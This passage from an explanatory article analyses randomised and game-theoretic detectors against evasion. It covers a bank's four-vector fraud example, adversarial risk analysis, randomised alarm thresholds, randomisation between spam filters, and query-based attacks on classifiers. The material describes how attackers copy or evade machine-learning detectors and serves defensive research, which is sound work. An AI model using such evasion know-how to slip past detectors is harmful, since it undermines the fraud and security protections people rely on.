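The second feature is worth 0.59 while it is secret and 0.29 once attackers know about it, so it loses about half of its benefit. The attacker has several equilibrium strategies in scenario 1, and the table uses the one with the fewest double accesses (36 per cent of attacks). With more double accesses, secrecy is worth less, and from 66 per cent upwards it adds nothing to the lasting benefit. Dritsoula and colleagues also found that the attacker's response greatly reduced the benefit. They warn that if attackers can easily discover a feature, the period of high payoffs may be too short to cover the cost of collecting it.

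In Scenario 3, the defender ends up slightly worse off than with a single feature because it tuned its classifier to attackers who had not noticed the change. To avoid this, the defender should compute the min-max strategy for both features from the beginning.

The lasting benefit of the second feature is that the defender flags fewer normal users. It does not stop attacks, since the attacker can expect 5.1 in both scenario 1 and scenario 4. In scenario 1, the defender flags everyone who accesses the server twice, which includes 9 per cent of normal users. With the second feature, it can spare those with a low ratio and flag only 1.8 per cent of normal users. The attacker could also keep a low ratio, but that would reduce its reward by 2.1, while the penalty for being caught is only 1.

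### If nobody knows the attackers' gains

A more basic objection is to the model's assumption of common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and probabilities. In the 2018 paper *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues criticise game-theoretic detection for this assumption, which they consider unrealistic in security. They propose adversarial risk analysis instead, in which the defender treats the attacker's choice as a random event and forecasts it.

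The defender makes the forecast by simulating many possible attackers. It draws each attacker's payoffs and beliefs about detection probabilities from distributions that express the defender's uncertainty, finds that attacker's best attack, and counts how often each vector comes up. It then flags an input whenever flagging has the higher expected payoff under the forecast. If the defender knew the attacker's payoffs and beliefs exactly, each possible change of a given input would have a forecast probability of 0 or 1, but uncertainty spreads the probability over several changes.

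Suppose the bank in the four-vector example knows what each payment is worth to the thief, but not what the thief believes. It assumes that the thief expects 00 and 01 to pass, and that the thief's estimates of π(10) and π(11) are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The simulated thieves then choose 11 in 71 per cent of cases, 10 in 21 per cent and 01 in 8 per cent. Always flagging 11 is clearly worthwhile against them. Flagging 10 would save 0.2 × 0.21 × 5 = 0.21 but cost 0.24 in false alarms, so the bank lets it through.

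| Bank's strategy | Payoff if the forecast is right | Payoff if the thief finds the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| flag 11, based on the forecast | −0.322 | −1.08 |
| min-max strategy | −0.608 | −0.608 |

Using the forecast nearly halves the loss if the forecast is right. But it leads to a fixed rule, and a thief who discovers the rule will switch to 10. The method suits a defender who has good information about attackers and can tell quickly when their behaviour changes. Its inputs include a distribution over the attacker's beliefs, which is harder to check against records than a gain.

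Dritsoula and colleagues assume common knowledge in their model, but they note that the equilibrium (min-max) strategy guarantees the defender's equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker doesn't know the defender's costs or doesn't respond sensibly.

This guarantee depends on the defender's losses rather than the attacker's motives. Suppose an undetected 11 is worth 20 to the thief but still takes only 10 from the bank. The thief can expect to gain 4 from it, but the bank still loses only 0.2 × 10 = 2 per attack on average, as planned. A bank usually knows what a fraudulent payment costs it far better than it knows what the thief does with the money. If the thief's gain differs from the bank's loss, a better strategy may exist, but the guaranteed payoff of −0.608 still holds. Only an error in the bank's losses can invalidate it, such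 as an undetected 11 taking 20 from the bank instead of the assumed 10.

### Evidence from real detectors

Most tests of randomised detectors on spam, malware and network data date from 2014 to 2018 and compare randomisation with the detectors of that time.

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný's *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014) is the closest work to the detection game. They asked how the operator of a real intrusion detection system should set its alarm threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the share of attacks a detector catches at each false alarm rate. In their model, an attacker can design an attack just weak enough to pass any given threshold, and stronger attacks earn the attacker more. Randomising over thresholds therefore pushes the attacker towards weaker attacks.

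In one computed strategy, the defender uses a high threshold, the best one for ordinary attacks, 54 per cent of the time. It uses a very strict threshold, with a false-alarm rate of almost 80 per cent, 13.5 per cent of the time. The attacker responds with less than half the intensity it would use against the best fixed threshold. Over 34 further ROC curves, randomising reduced the defender's expected cost by 5 to 20 per cent, and by 15 per cent on average, if the defender committed first. With simultaneous moves, the average reduction was 9 per cent. The two averages differ because the game is not equivalent to a zero-sum game. Randomising between just two thresholds achieved a substantial part of the reduction.

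The saving is similar to the 16 per cent in the four-vector example. But only the ROC curves are real; Lisý and colleagues chose the costs and computed the attackers' responses, so the result shows how much randomising would save against attackers who behave as the model assumes.

Vorobeychik and Li measured how well an attacker can copy a spam filter by observing its decisions. Using e-mail from the energy company Enron, they split the features into two halves, trained a filter on each, and chose between the two filters at random. This made the attacker's copies considerably less accurate. The advantage faded when the filters had more training data, because two well-trained filters mostly agree.

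The theory of randomising between two filters distinguishes tailored attacks from indiscriminate ones. If an attacker tailors one input to evade a particular filter, the defender should choose between the two filters with equal probability, however accurate each is. The expected error is then 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the filters disagree. Two filters with error rates of 5 per cent can disagree on at most 10 per cent of inputs, so a tailored attack still succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. If attacks are indiscriminate, as much spam is, the defender should usually use the more accurate filter. Randomising between two good filters therefore gives much less protection than commonly believed. The linear program avoids this limit because it can set every detection probability.

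Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let the learner and the attacker each choose a probability distribution, with the learner's defined over the parameters of a support vector machine. They tested the method on handwritten digits, spam and malware in PDF files. It balanced detection and false alarms better than the leading secure classifiers of the time, even against attacks it was not designed for. This matters because a real defender never knows the exact form of the next attack. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to random forests during both training and use, and also reported greater robustness on intrusion and spam data. Neither method computes a min-max strategy over all classifiers, so these results support randomising in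 general more than they support the linear program.

Research on image classifiers has produced conflicting claims about randomisation. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) cites a game-theoretic result from 2020 that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one, and examines how attackers can defeat randomised ensembles. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) explains much of the conflict. A random mixture can beat every classifier in the set it draws from, but with two classes there is always a deterministic classifier, possibly outside that set, that does at least as well. As noted earlier, this two-class result does not apply to the detection game, where the vectors differ in value to the attacker.

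*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports a newer test whose results are consistent with the experiments of Lucas and colleagues. The defense protects a model against attackers who send queries and use the returned scores to improve their inputs. Its random and deterministic versions performed almost identically under every attack tactic tried. The deterministic version switches between two kinds of response in a pattern that approximates the random one, so an attacker faces nearly the same odds. A fraud detector could use a secret key to do the same, as long as thieves cannot work out the pattern.
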